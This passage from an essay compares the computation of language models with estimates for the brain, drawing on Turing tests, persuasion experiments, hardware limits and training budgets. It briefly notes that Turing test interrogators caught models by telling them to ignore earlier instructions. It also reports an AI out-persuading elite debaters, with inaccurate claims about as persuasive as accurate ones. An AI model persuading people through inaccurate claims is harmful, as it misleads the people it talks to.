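| Whole-brain figure (operations per second) | 1 percent of the brain | 10 percent of the brain | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 10^14 | 0.9 | 9 | 87 |
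| 10^15 | 9 | 87 | 870 |
| 10^16 | 87 | 870 | 8,700 |

The ratio runs from about 0.1 to 8,700, so whether GPT-3 uses more computing than the brain can depend on which share and brain estimate are chosen. GPT-3 uses more in only three of the twelve cases, and two of those are close to a tie. Changing the brain estimate changes the ratio by up to a factor of 1,000, and changing the share changes it by up to a factor of 100.

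Using the measured 3.5 percent for the language network gives ratios of about 0.3, 3, 30 and 300. GPT-3 and the network use the same amount of computing if the whole brain performs 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second, well within the range of respectable estimates. So even if researchers knew the network's share exactly, they would need a better estimate for the whole brain to say which uses more.

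Newer models need less computing than GPT-3, so they compare more favourably with the brain. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s at speaking pace, slightly less than 3.5 percent of the lowest brain estimate. It uses more than the brain's share for language in only one of the table's twelve cases, where that share is 1 percent of 10^13 FLOP/s. It also reasons and writes code far better than GPT-3, which strengthens the case for comparing it with more of the brain than the language network.

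### Predicting brain activity from language models

If language models and the brain's language areas did the same calculation, comparing their operations would make more sense. Researchers have looked for similarities by giving people and models the same sentences. They record brain activity and the models' activations, the lists of numbers computed in each layer. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the activations, and test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

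In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) found that the most powerful models they tested predicted brain responses about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed, at least on some datasets. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) compared many models to find out what makes some more brain-like than others. Their conclusion was more cautious, as the title suggests.

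In *Correspondence between the layered structure of deep language models*, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) found that the order of the layers in GPT-2's largest version matched the order in which activity unfolded in the brain's language areas after each word. But surprising words set off additional brain activity that had no counterpart in the model.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that the similarity between language models and the brain holds across languages, but not in the way some explanations predict. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) links the strength of the match to a model's training data rather than to the language's structural type. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that expert models better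 match the brain systems that correspond to their expertise. That would fit the argument that language models perform some functions of brain areas outside the language network.

These studies don't settle what share of the brain to use in the comparison. Casto and colleagues point out that activations from language models can predict responses to a story across much of the cortex, well beyond the language network. Predicting an area's responses well therefore doesn't show that the area specialises in language.

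Researchers also disagree about what the similarities mean. Cannell considers it uncontroversial that language models and the language areas perform mostly the same computations, because the task determines the solution. Bowers and colleagues (2023) object to this kind of inference in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which also discusses language models. They argue that two systems can produce correlated activity while working in different ways, and that researchers need controlled experiments to tell whether they work alike. Casto and colleagues cite a finding that supports this caution. Image-processing networks do a very different job from the language areas, yet they can also predict how those areas respond to sentences, probably because pictures and sentences both reflect the structure of the world.

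Byrnes made a similar objection with a thought experiment. Suppose the brain's visual areas were a convolutional network, but scientists had invented only fully connected networks, which have separate parameters for every position in a picture instead of reusing them. The scientists would find similar features in similar layers of the brain and their networks, and might conclude that the brain was fully connected too. They would be wrong about the design and probably about the amount of computing, since a fully connected network can need far more operations to process the same picture.

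## How human-like the models' language is

How much computing a model needs to produce human-like language depends on how human-likeness is tested. In 2020, readers could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. Language models have since passed for people in live typed conversations and changed more minds than champion debaters. But software can still identify most of their writing as machine-generated, and few listeners mistake their voices for human ones.

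### Reading GPT-3's articles

Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones. They showed the model three articles as examples, gave it the title and subtitle of another, and had it write the text, which averaged about 200 words. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time. People were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest version of the model. With the full GPT-3, which has 1,400 times as many parameters, they were right 52 percent of the time, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models.

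In another experiment cited in the survey, people trained with special instructions and examples still identified the source of a text correctly only about 55 percent of the time. Readers do better with longer passages, and false details can reveal that a model wrote an article, since GPT-3 had no information about the event behind the headline. But readers can't question an article, so the experiment with GPT-3's news articles showed only that it could write a few plausible paragraphs.

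### The three-party Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports running this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator chatted with the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. Each participant was the interrogator in four rounds and the person being questioned in four others. The 1,023 rounds had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

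A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person. If interrogators can't tell the system from the person, the win rate should be about 50 percent. It might also be about 50 percent if they aren't trying, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

Every language model received a prompt with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, a longer "persona" prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment with 205 people from Prolific, each game lasted 15 minutes. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

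| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
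| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games, meaning that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, did about as well as the people it competed against. It won 45 percent of its games with the students, close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance, and 223 of 398 games (56 percent) across all three experiments.

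Win rates are a poor guide to how much computing a system uses. Llama won only 38 percent of its games without the persona prompt, although it uses the same number of operations per token either way. In the UC San Diego news article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. GPT-4o, which had no persona prompt, did no better than ELIZA, a program that needs almost no computing. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

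Turing test results are a limited guide to intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most often right when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its earlier instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. They also suggest using interrogators with expertise in AI or psychology, who might be harder to fool.

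### The computing behind Llama's result

Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful of these models for the comparison with the brain, because its size is public. It is a dense model that uses 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so at a speaking pace of 3.3 tokens per second it performs

8.1 × 10^11 × 3.3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Llama's rate is about a quarter of 10^13 operations per second, the lowest of the common estimates for the brain, and 1/37 of Moravec's 10^14. The comparison with the brain's language network alone is less favourable to the model. With 3.5 percent of the brain's operations, that network would match Llama if the whole brain performed about 8 × 10^13 per second.

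The typed conversations were slower than speech. In the 15-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages, each limited to 300 characters. Even if every message had reached that limit, the two sides together would have produced only about 1,500 tokens, or 1.6 per second. At that rate, Llama would have needed at most about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s on average to read and write the conversation. Processing the prompt adds to this, but a program that stores its earlier calculations has to do it only once.

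A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, has done well at imitating group discussions in the style of social media. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real discussions with ones a model had written. They identified the real one 61 percent of the time overall, and less often when the model was Llama 3 70B than when it was GPT-4o. Llama 3 70B is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, so it performs about 4.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s at speaking pace. The participants only read the discussions, which is an easier test for the model than a live conversation.

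### Differences that people miss

A computer can measure differences between two texts that seem equally human to a reader. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89 percent of the time. The original interrogators had been right in 55 percent of the same games.

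The persona prompt lowered the interrogators' accuracy from 69 to 40 percent, but GPTZero did about equally well with and without it. GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which suggests that it detects features typical of language models' text rather than of machine-generated text in general.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found that people could tell both GPT-4's and GPT-5's answers from a person's, but had more difficulty with GPT-5's. More than 3,800 people read short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. For each story, they compared an answer by a person with one by GPT-4 or GPT-5 and tried to tell which was which. On a scale where guessing would score 0, they scored between 1.1 and 1.4 against GPT-4, but only 0.3 to 0.8 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it did the same task.

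A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated the human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3 percent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5 percent. GPT-5's writing is closer to human writing than GPT-4's, but much of the change in how well people told the answers apart comes from people missing differences that remain. A model that can fool people therefore may not produce the same range of language as they do.

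### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of linguistic ability. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" rather than "is on the table". Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, for example to work out where to look for the keys after a guest has cleared the table. *Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on whether the models understand language, describes this as the difference between being good at language and being good at thought.

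The distinction between formal and functional competence draws on evidence that people with severe aphasia can lose much of their language and still reason. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time surprisingly good at formal competence. But the models' functional competence was uneven, and often depended on special training or on connecting the model to other programs.

Developers have since built both of these aids into their products, as reasoning models and agents. This has greatly improved functional competence, but it can take many more tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro does much worse on demanding tasks without its reasoning mode, though its sentences are presumably just as grammatical. A figure for the computing a model uses at speaking pace therefore covers fluent language and whatever reasoning the model can do without extra tokens.

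Nobody knows how to count the operations a model spends on grammar, so they can't be compared separately with the brain's language network. Language models have no built-in division between formal and functional abilities, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether training produces one.

### Persuasion against experts

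Persuasion is a practical test of functional competence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations with human or AI partners, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the partner tried to persuade them to support a British policy proposal, which they rated from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

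The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

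The AI lost this advantage when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When the AI was held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Its checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

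Typing speed may explain part of the AI's advantage. The debaters' replies work out to about 0.8 tokens per second, close to ordinary typing speed. The unrestricted AI wrote about 2,500 tokens in a typical 14-minute conversation, or three per second, which is roughly the pace of continuous speech. A debater who spoke might therefore deliver about as much material as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversations and note that people could be more or less persuasive in speech.

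In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. The changes in political opinion also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

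### Remaining differences

Language models need far more words than people do to learn a language. Someone who heard speech at audiobook pace for 16 hours a day, which is more than anyone hears, would hear about 1.4 billion tokens by the age of 20. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 times as many, and Qwen3-8B on about 26,000 times as many. People also learn from what they see and do. The gap matters more when comparing training than when comparing speaking, because a finished model no longer needs its training text.

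GPT-3 was clearly weak at long conversations. At speaking pace, its limit of 2,048 tokens would have made it lose the beginning after about ten minutes. Later models can handle far longer texts, and so far there is little sign that somewhat longer conversations make them easier to tell from people. Interrogators did slightly better against Llama in the longer of the five-minute games, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference. Hager and colleagues also found that longer conversations weren't consistently easier for people or software to judge. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, which could reveal lapses of memory or consistency that 15 minutes of small talk would not.

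Imitating a particular person is harder than passing for a stranger. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two partners and tried to pick the real person. They chose the system over a friend imitating the person in 7 of 10 rounds, but the real person over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be due to chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related experiment in which current methods failed to fool people who knew the person but did much better with strangers.

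Models do worse in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, listeners judged human speakers to be human 87 percent of the time in English. They judged the best of eleven systems to be human 38 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 26 percent. So the text results support comparing models with the parts of the brain that handle language and thought, but not with those that control the voice.

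### The standard each model has met

The table gives each model's computing rate at 3.3 tokens per second. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The last row uses the earlier rough estimate of 6 × 10^10 to 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per token for closed models of 2026.

| Standard of language | Model | FLOP/s at speaking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Readers could barely tell its short news articles from human ones | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
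| Readers often mistook its group discussions for real ones | Llama 3 70B | 4.6 × 10^11 |
| Passed as human in 5- and 15-minute typed conversations, with a persona prompt | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.7 × 10^12 |
| Passed as human in typed conversations, with a persona prompt | GPT-4.5 (5 minutes), GPT-5 (15 minutes) | unknown |
| Matched coached elite debaters at human typing speed | closed models of 2025 and 2026 | roughly 2 × 10^11 to 4 × 10^12 |

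The range for the closed models assumes they did no hidden reasoning. If they used 23 times as many tokens, as GPT-5 did at high effort on a set of tests, the top of the range would rise to about 10^14.

Llama 3.1 405B is the only model of known size here that has passed a live Turing test, at 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Newer mixture-of-experts models might pass as human with less computing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, needs about an eighth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but none of these experiments included it.

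## The machines needed to run and train the models

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when people would be able to buy a machine as fast as the brain. They rated machines by peak capacity, the most operations per second a machine can perform. A language model talking to one person uses very little of its machine's capacity. GPT-3 generating text at speaking pace performs about a ninth as many operations per second as the lowest of the common estimates for the brain. But a machine large enough to hold GPT-3 can perform two and a half times Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

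### GPT-3 on eight chips

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes (GB) at the usual two bytes each. The larger version of NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip for AI, holds 80 GB (NVIDIA, 2021), so the model needs at least five of them. The chips come on boards of four or eight, so eight is the natural choice.

| | One A100 | Eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| Peak capacity (16-bit arithmetic) | 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
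| Memory bandwidth | 2,039 GB per second | 16,312 GB per second |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. It matters because every new token needs every parameter, and the part of the chip that does the arithmetic has room for only a tiny fraction of them at a time. Each forward pass therefore has to read all 350 GB again:

16,312 ÷ 350 ≈ 46.6 forward passes per second.

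One user can get at most about 46 tokens per second from this machine, however fast its arithmetic is. At 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that rate uses 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.65 percent of the machine's peak capacity. At a speaking pace of 3.3 tokens per second, the model uses about 0.05 percent.

An A100 can perform about 153 floating-point operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. But each two-byte parameter is used in only one multiplication and one addition per token, or one operation per byte, so the chip spends most of that time waiting for data.

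Real machines are slower still, partly because the chips have to exchange results. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares theoretical limits of this kind with published benchmark results and finds that most set-ups reach 20 to 50 percent of the limit.

The eight chips have the capacity of 25 brains on Moravec's estimate of 10^14, but the work they do for a single user at top speed equals only about a sixth of one brain. The capacity figure matches the old forecasts but overstates the computing the conversation requires. A chip with a hundredth of the A100's arithmetic speed and the same memory could generate text just as fast for one person.

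### Sharing a machine among many users

Companies avoid most of this waste by batching, or running many users' texts through the model together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for the whole batch. On an A100, a batch needs about 153 tokens before the limit becomes the chip's arithmetic speed rather than how fast it reads memory. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives an equivalent figure of 295 tokens for the H100, a newer chip, using one-byte numbers.

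The same article works through an example with two H100s and a model of about 70 billion parameters. With 64 users, each step takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each user gets 78 tokens per second and the machine produces about 5,000 in total. A single user would get about 96 tokens per second, so sharing the machine among 64 users slows each one by less than a fifth and multiplies the total output by about 50. It also raises the share of capacity in use from about 0.3 percent to 18 percent.

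The machine can read one user's prompt efficiently without batching it with other users' requests, because the prompt's own tokens form a batch. In this example, it reads 1,024 tokens in 37 milliseconds with its arithmetic units fully occupied. That is almost three times as long as it takes to write one token for each of the 64 users.

Batches can't grow indefinitely, because users share the parameters but not the stored lists that attention needs. For GPT-3 with ordinary attention, those lists take

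2 × 96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes = 4.7 million bytes per token,

or 9.7 GB for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. The eight A100s have 290 GB left after loading the parameters, which is enough for 30 such conversations. Each step then has to read the full 640 GB, so the machine manages 25 steps per second and about 760 tokens per second in total. That uses about 11 percent of its capacity. Each user's share of the capacity is about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly less than Moravec's figure for one brain.

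An estimate for GPT-4 is similar. SemiAnalysis calculated that 128 A100s could produce a million tokens for $4.90. If each chip costs $1 an hour, this is 57 tokens per second per chip. That would use about a tenth of the chip's capacity if GPT-4 has 280 billion active parameters, a figure that is unconfirmed. Newer designs allow bigger batches because they store less data per token. The 70-billion-parameter model in the H100 example stores 0.16 million bytes per token, 1/29 of GPT-3's figure.

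Llama 3.1 405B, the model of known size that passed as human in live conversations, also runs on a fairly small machine when many people share it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing, announced that it had reached 800 tokens per second with the model in its own benchmark, using four of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. That figure is the total output, not the speed one user would see, and it is enough to generate text at the pace of speech for about 240 people at once.

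Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic needed for each token, but all their parameters still have to be held in memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill twenty A100s. Generating text for one person at speaking pace would use about 0.005 percent of those chips' 16-bit computing capacity, a ninth of the share GPT-3 would use on its eight A100s. Batching also helps mixture-of-experts models less when batches are small, because different users' tokens go to different experts and fewer tokens share each parameter.

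### Memory

Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, by allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. Erdil gets the same figure by treating each synapse as a parameter stored in 8 bits. GPT-3's parameters take up about 1/290 of that amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro's would take up about 1/60 at one byte each.

Moravec thought the match between 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS was not a coincidence. He observed that throughout the history of computing, machines had had about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS, so they could go through their whole memory in about a second. Customers kept the ratio steady by buying more of whichever they were short of. He wrote that a machine with much less memory for its speed seems fast but can only run small programs.

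AI chips no longer follow that ratio. If a FLOP is counted as an instruction, as the brain comparisons usually do, the eight A100s have about 0.00026 megabytes per MIPS, nearly 4,000 times less than Moravec's rule. Holding his 10^14 bytes in chip memory would take 1,250 A100s, whose combined capacity of 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s is almost 4,000 times his figure for the brain's speed.

GPT-3 fits Moravec's rule quite well. At speaking pace, it performs 1.2 million MIPS and occupies 350,000 megabytes, or 0.3 megabytes per MIPS. It has to run through its parameters once per token, and people speak a token about every 0.3 seconds. Moravec argued that computers that deal with people end up near his ratio because they work at human speed, as a dense language model does when talking to one person. The chips have so much extra arithmetic capacity because their makers designed them for training and for serving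 many users.

### One gaming card or a hundred

When Byrnes and Cannell debated the hardware for human-level AI in 2023, they disagreed more about memory than arithmetic. Byrnes argued that a single RTX 4090 would probably be enough. This gaming card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to his upper bound of 10^14, and has 24 GB of memory. Cannell replied that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large matrices together, as it does with a big batch. A brain-sized model processing one input at a time would have to read about one byte for each operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. The card reads 10^12 bytes per second, so running the model would take a hundred cards. He thought training would take about a thousand because of the memory needed.

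GPT-3's performance on the A100s supports Cannell's point about the hardware. The remaining dispute is about how much stored information a thought has to draw on. Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores only about 10 GB. He started from GPT-3, which he thought could shrink to 100 GB without losing much, and guessed that it holds a hundred times as much knowledge as any one person has about subjects such as grammar and celebrity gossip. One person's knowledge of such subjects would then take up about 1 GB. He assumed that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, so he multiplied by ten. As a check, he calculated that someone would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, which seemed like rather a lot to him.

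An RTX 4090 could read 10 GB a hundred times per second. Byrnes also doubted that each thought requires reading all 10 GB. A friend's hint can bring back a memory that a picture did not, so people evidently don't search everything they know each time they think.

Cannell objected that information content is the wrong measure, because he thinks the brain is built for quick access, and such a structure is often much larger than the same information compressed. Byrnes later considered a figure of 100 GB for the information stored and thought it would change little. But that much data would no longer fit on the card, and the card could read it only ten times per second.

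Later language models provide some evidence for Byrnes. Models that fit in 16 GB now write and answer questions better than GPT-3 did, so a great deal of human knowledge can be stored in little memory. But they don't keep learning as they work, and Byrnes considers such learning essential for human-level AI. It would also make batching harder. A hundred cards could serve many copies of one model, which reduces the hardware needed per copy, but only if the copies share the same parameters. If each copy learned from its own experience, their parameters would diverge, and the cards would have to read every copy's changes separately.

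### Communication in brains and computers

Computers also spend time moving information between their parts, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how a brain would compare on that measure. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The benchmark builds a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, and times how fast a computer can search through it. In the brain, the neurons are the points, the synapses are the links, and a signal crossing a synapse counts as one traversal:

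(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

This estimate also counts synapse events, so it agrees with the earlier ones. Its advantage is that a computer's score measures the same kind of event, so nobody has to decide how much arithmetic a synapse is equivalent to. AI Impacts also suspects that communication is a bottleneck for the brain, which uses much of its energy and volume to carry signals over distances. The estimate assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step in the benchmark, and it ignores communication inside neurons.

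*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) summarised an estimate that the brain is between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia, then the best supercomputer, which ran at 2.3 × 10^13 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace expected the price to fall to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029.

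Computers have since moved well into the range estimated for the brain. Japan's Fugaku led one edition of the official Graph500 list with 2.0 × 10^14 TEPS, and NVIDIA has since reported 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS from a first-place run on 8,192 H100s. The price of this performance has fallen more slowly than Grace expected. At that run's speed per chip, matching the brain would take 360 to 12,800 H100s, which would cost $360 to $12,800 an hour even at only $1 per chip per hour. But the run was an attempt at a speed record, and a smaller machine might do the same work more cheaply.

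The comparison depends heavily on the type of work. Those 8,192 chips have a peak capacity of about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 80,000 brains on Moravec's estimate. By TEPS, they equal between 0.6 and 23 brains. Chips of this kind are much better at multiplying full grids of numbers than at following scattered links. A language model mostly multiplies full grids, so it avoids the work at which the brain compares best, but a program that copied the brain's wiring would have to follow scattered links.

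### What $1,000 bought

In 1988, Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^13 operations per second by 2030. That happened about thirteen years early, in 2017, when the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti gaming card launched at $699 and could perform 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A complete computer cost more, but not enough to change the date by much.

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, launched in 2022 at $1,599, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic and about 1.65 × 10^14 in the 16-bit matrix multiplication that language models use. That means $1,000 bought roughly 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in the first case and 10^14 in the second. Moravec was right about speed by either measure, and adjusting for inflation makes the result look slightly better, since $1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,800 in 2022.

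Hans Moravec forecast that a machine performing 10^14 operations per second would also have 10^14 bytes of memory. He was wrong about the memory, since the RTX 4090 has 24 GB, about 1/4,000 of that amount.

| Forecast | Speed for about $1,000 | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 book | 10^13 | by 2030 | about 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 paper | 10^14 | 2020s | about 2022, in 16-bit arithmetic |
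| Kurzweil, 2005 book | 10^16 | about 2020 | not yet |

Matching Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s would take ten H100s, each of which costs tens of thousands of dollars. But computers can compete with human labour without selling for $1,000, because people can rent them by the hour. In 2023, eight A100s rented for less than $10 an hour. At that price, the 32 needed to match Kurzweil's estimate would cost about $40 an hour, less than many professionals charge. Grace calculated in 2015 that Kurzweil's estimate implied a cost of $100 an hour by about 2019. By that measure, Kurzweil was wrong by at most a few years.

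According to Epoch AI, a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that costs under $2,500, can run models that perform as well as the world's best did 6 to 12 months earlier. The table uses Epoch AI's data, which end in August 2025. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the LMArena rating is based on people's votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers.

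| Model | Fits on one gaming card | GPQA-Diamond (percent) | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | no | 31 | 1,275 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | no | 49 | 1,343 |
| Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | yes | 67 | 1,346 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (July 2025) | yes | 71 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | no | 85 | 1,461 |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The votes partly guard against this problem, and Qwen3 32B is level with GPT-4o in them.

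Qwen3 32B would take up about 16 GB at half a byte per parameter, which fits even on the older RTX 4090. The card could generate up to 60 tokens per second, using 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 5 percent of its ordinary computing capacity. So a machine that roughly matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed can run a fluent language model.

The largest models still don't fit on one RTX 5090. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 200 GB even at half a byte per parameter, or seven of these cards. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that by late 2027 a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, among the largest open models of 2026. Osman calls this conservative, but the card can't hold GLM-5.2 itself, so the prediction depends on somebody building a more efficient model.

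### Training and a human lifetime

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight A100s four years at full capacity. The finished model would use the same amount of computing by generating text at speaking pace for about 8,600 years without a break. Each of the 300 billion training tokens took three times as much arithmetic as generating a token does, so training took as much arithmetic as generating 900 billion tokens.

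Erdil multiplies his figures for the brain's computing per second by roughly a billion seconds, the length of a person's first 30 years, and gets a range of 10^23 to 10^25. GPT-3's training total is near the bottom of that range.

Erdil thinks evolution's work in shaping the brain should not count toward the computing needed to train it. The human genome contains about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. It can describe the brain's general layout and way of learning, so he compares evolution to the researchers who design a network and its training method. Moravec noticed the same mismatch in 1998 and concluded that most of what the brain knows must be learned.

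Later models took far more computing to train than GPT-3. The table estimates this computing at six FLOP per active parameter per token. The figures for GPT-4 come from SemiAnalysis, and those for Llama come from Meta.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Years of its own speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8,600 |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 370,000 |
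| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 450,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1 million |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took between 4 and 380 times as many operations as Erdil estimates a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 reach about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 to 5,000 times Erdil's estimates, though the companies publish too little to check these figures. Training a small model can still take a number of operations within the human range, as it did for Qwen3-8B.

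The brain's total also includes computation unrelated to learning language. Cannell, starting from a lower figure for the whole brain, estimated that the language areas alone perform 10^21 to 10^22 operations over a similar period. By that estimate, training GPT-3 took 30 to 300 times as many operations as a person's language areas perform.

People and models also divide their computing between learning and working very differently. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. Training GPT-3 took as much computing as thousands of years of its use, and training Qwen3-8B took as much as about a million years of its use. Developers can justify so much training because they train a model once and copy it. If a million people each listened to GPT-3 for 76 hours, running it would take as much arithmetic as training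 it did.

### Moravec's factory

Moravec guessed that the factory computers that train robots would be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. He pointed out that programs for recognising text and speech already took months or years to train, but each customer's copy came fully trained.

A computer a thousand times as fast as his figure for the brain would perform 10^17 operations per second. If fully used, it could train GPT-3 in about 36 days. Training GPT-4 would take it seven years, based on unconfirmed figures, and training Llama 3.1 405B would take twelve.

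His ratio has held up better than his absolute figure. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, and eight H100s can hold the finished model at one byte per parameter, so the training cluster was about 2,000 times the size of the machine needed to run a copy. The ratio is much larger when measured in operations per second. During training, Meta's chips performed more than a million times as many as one copy of the model does at speaking pace, because a single conversation leaves nearly all of its machine's capacity unused.

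### The text that models and children learn from

Children learn to talk from far less language than models are trained on. A child who hears four hours of speech a day at audiobook pace takes in about 175 million tokens by age ten. GPT-3 trained on 1,700 times as many, and Llama 3.1 405B on almost 90,000 times as many.

Cannell attributes the gap to a trade-off between the size of a network and the amount of data it learns from. A larger network learns more from each example but needs more computation to process it. The brain has many synapses and little time to gather experience, so it benefits from being large. AI developers train smaller models for longer because they have plenty of text and memory is expensive.

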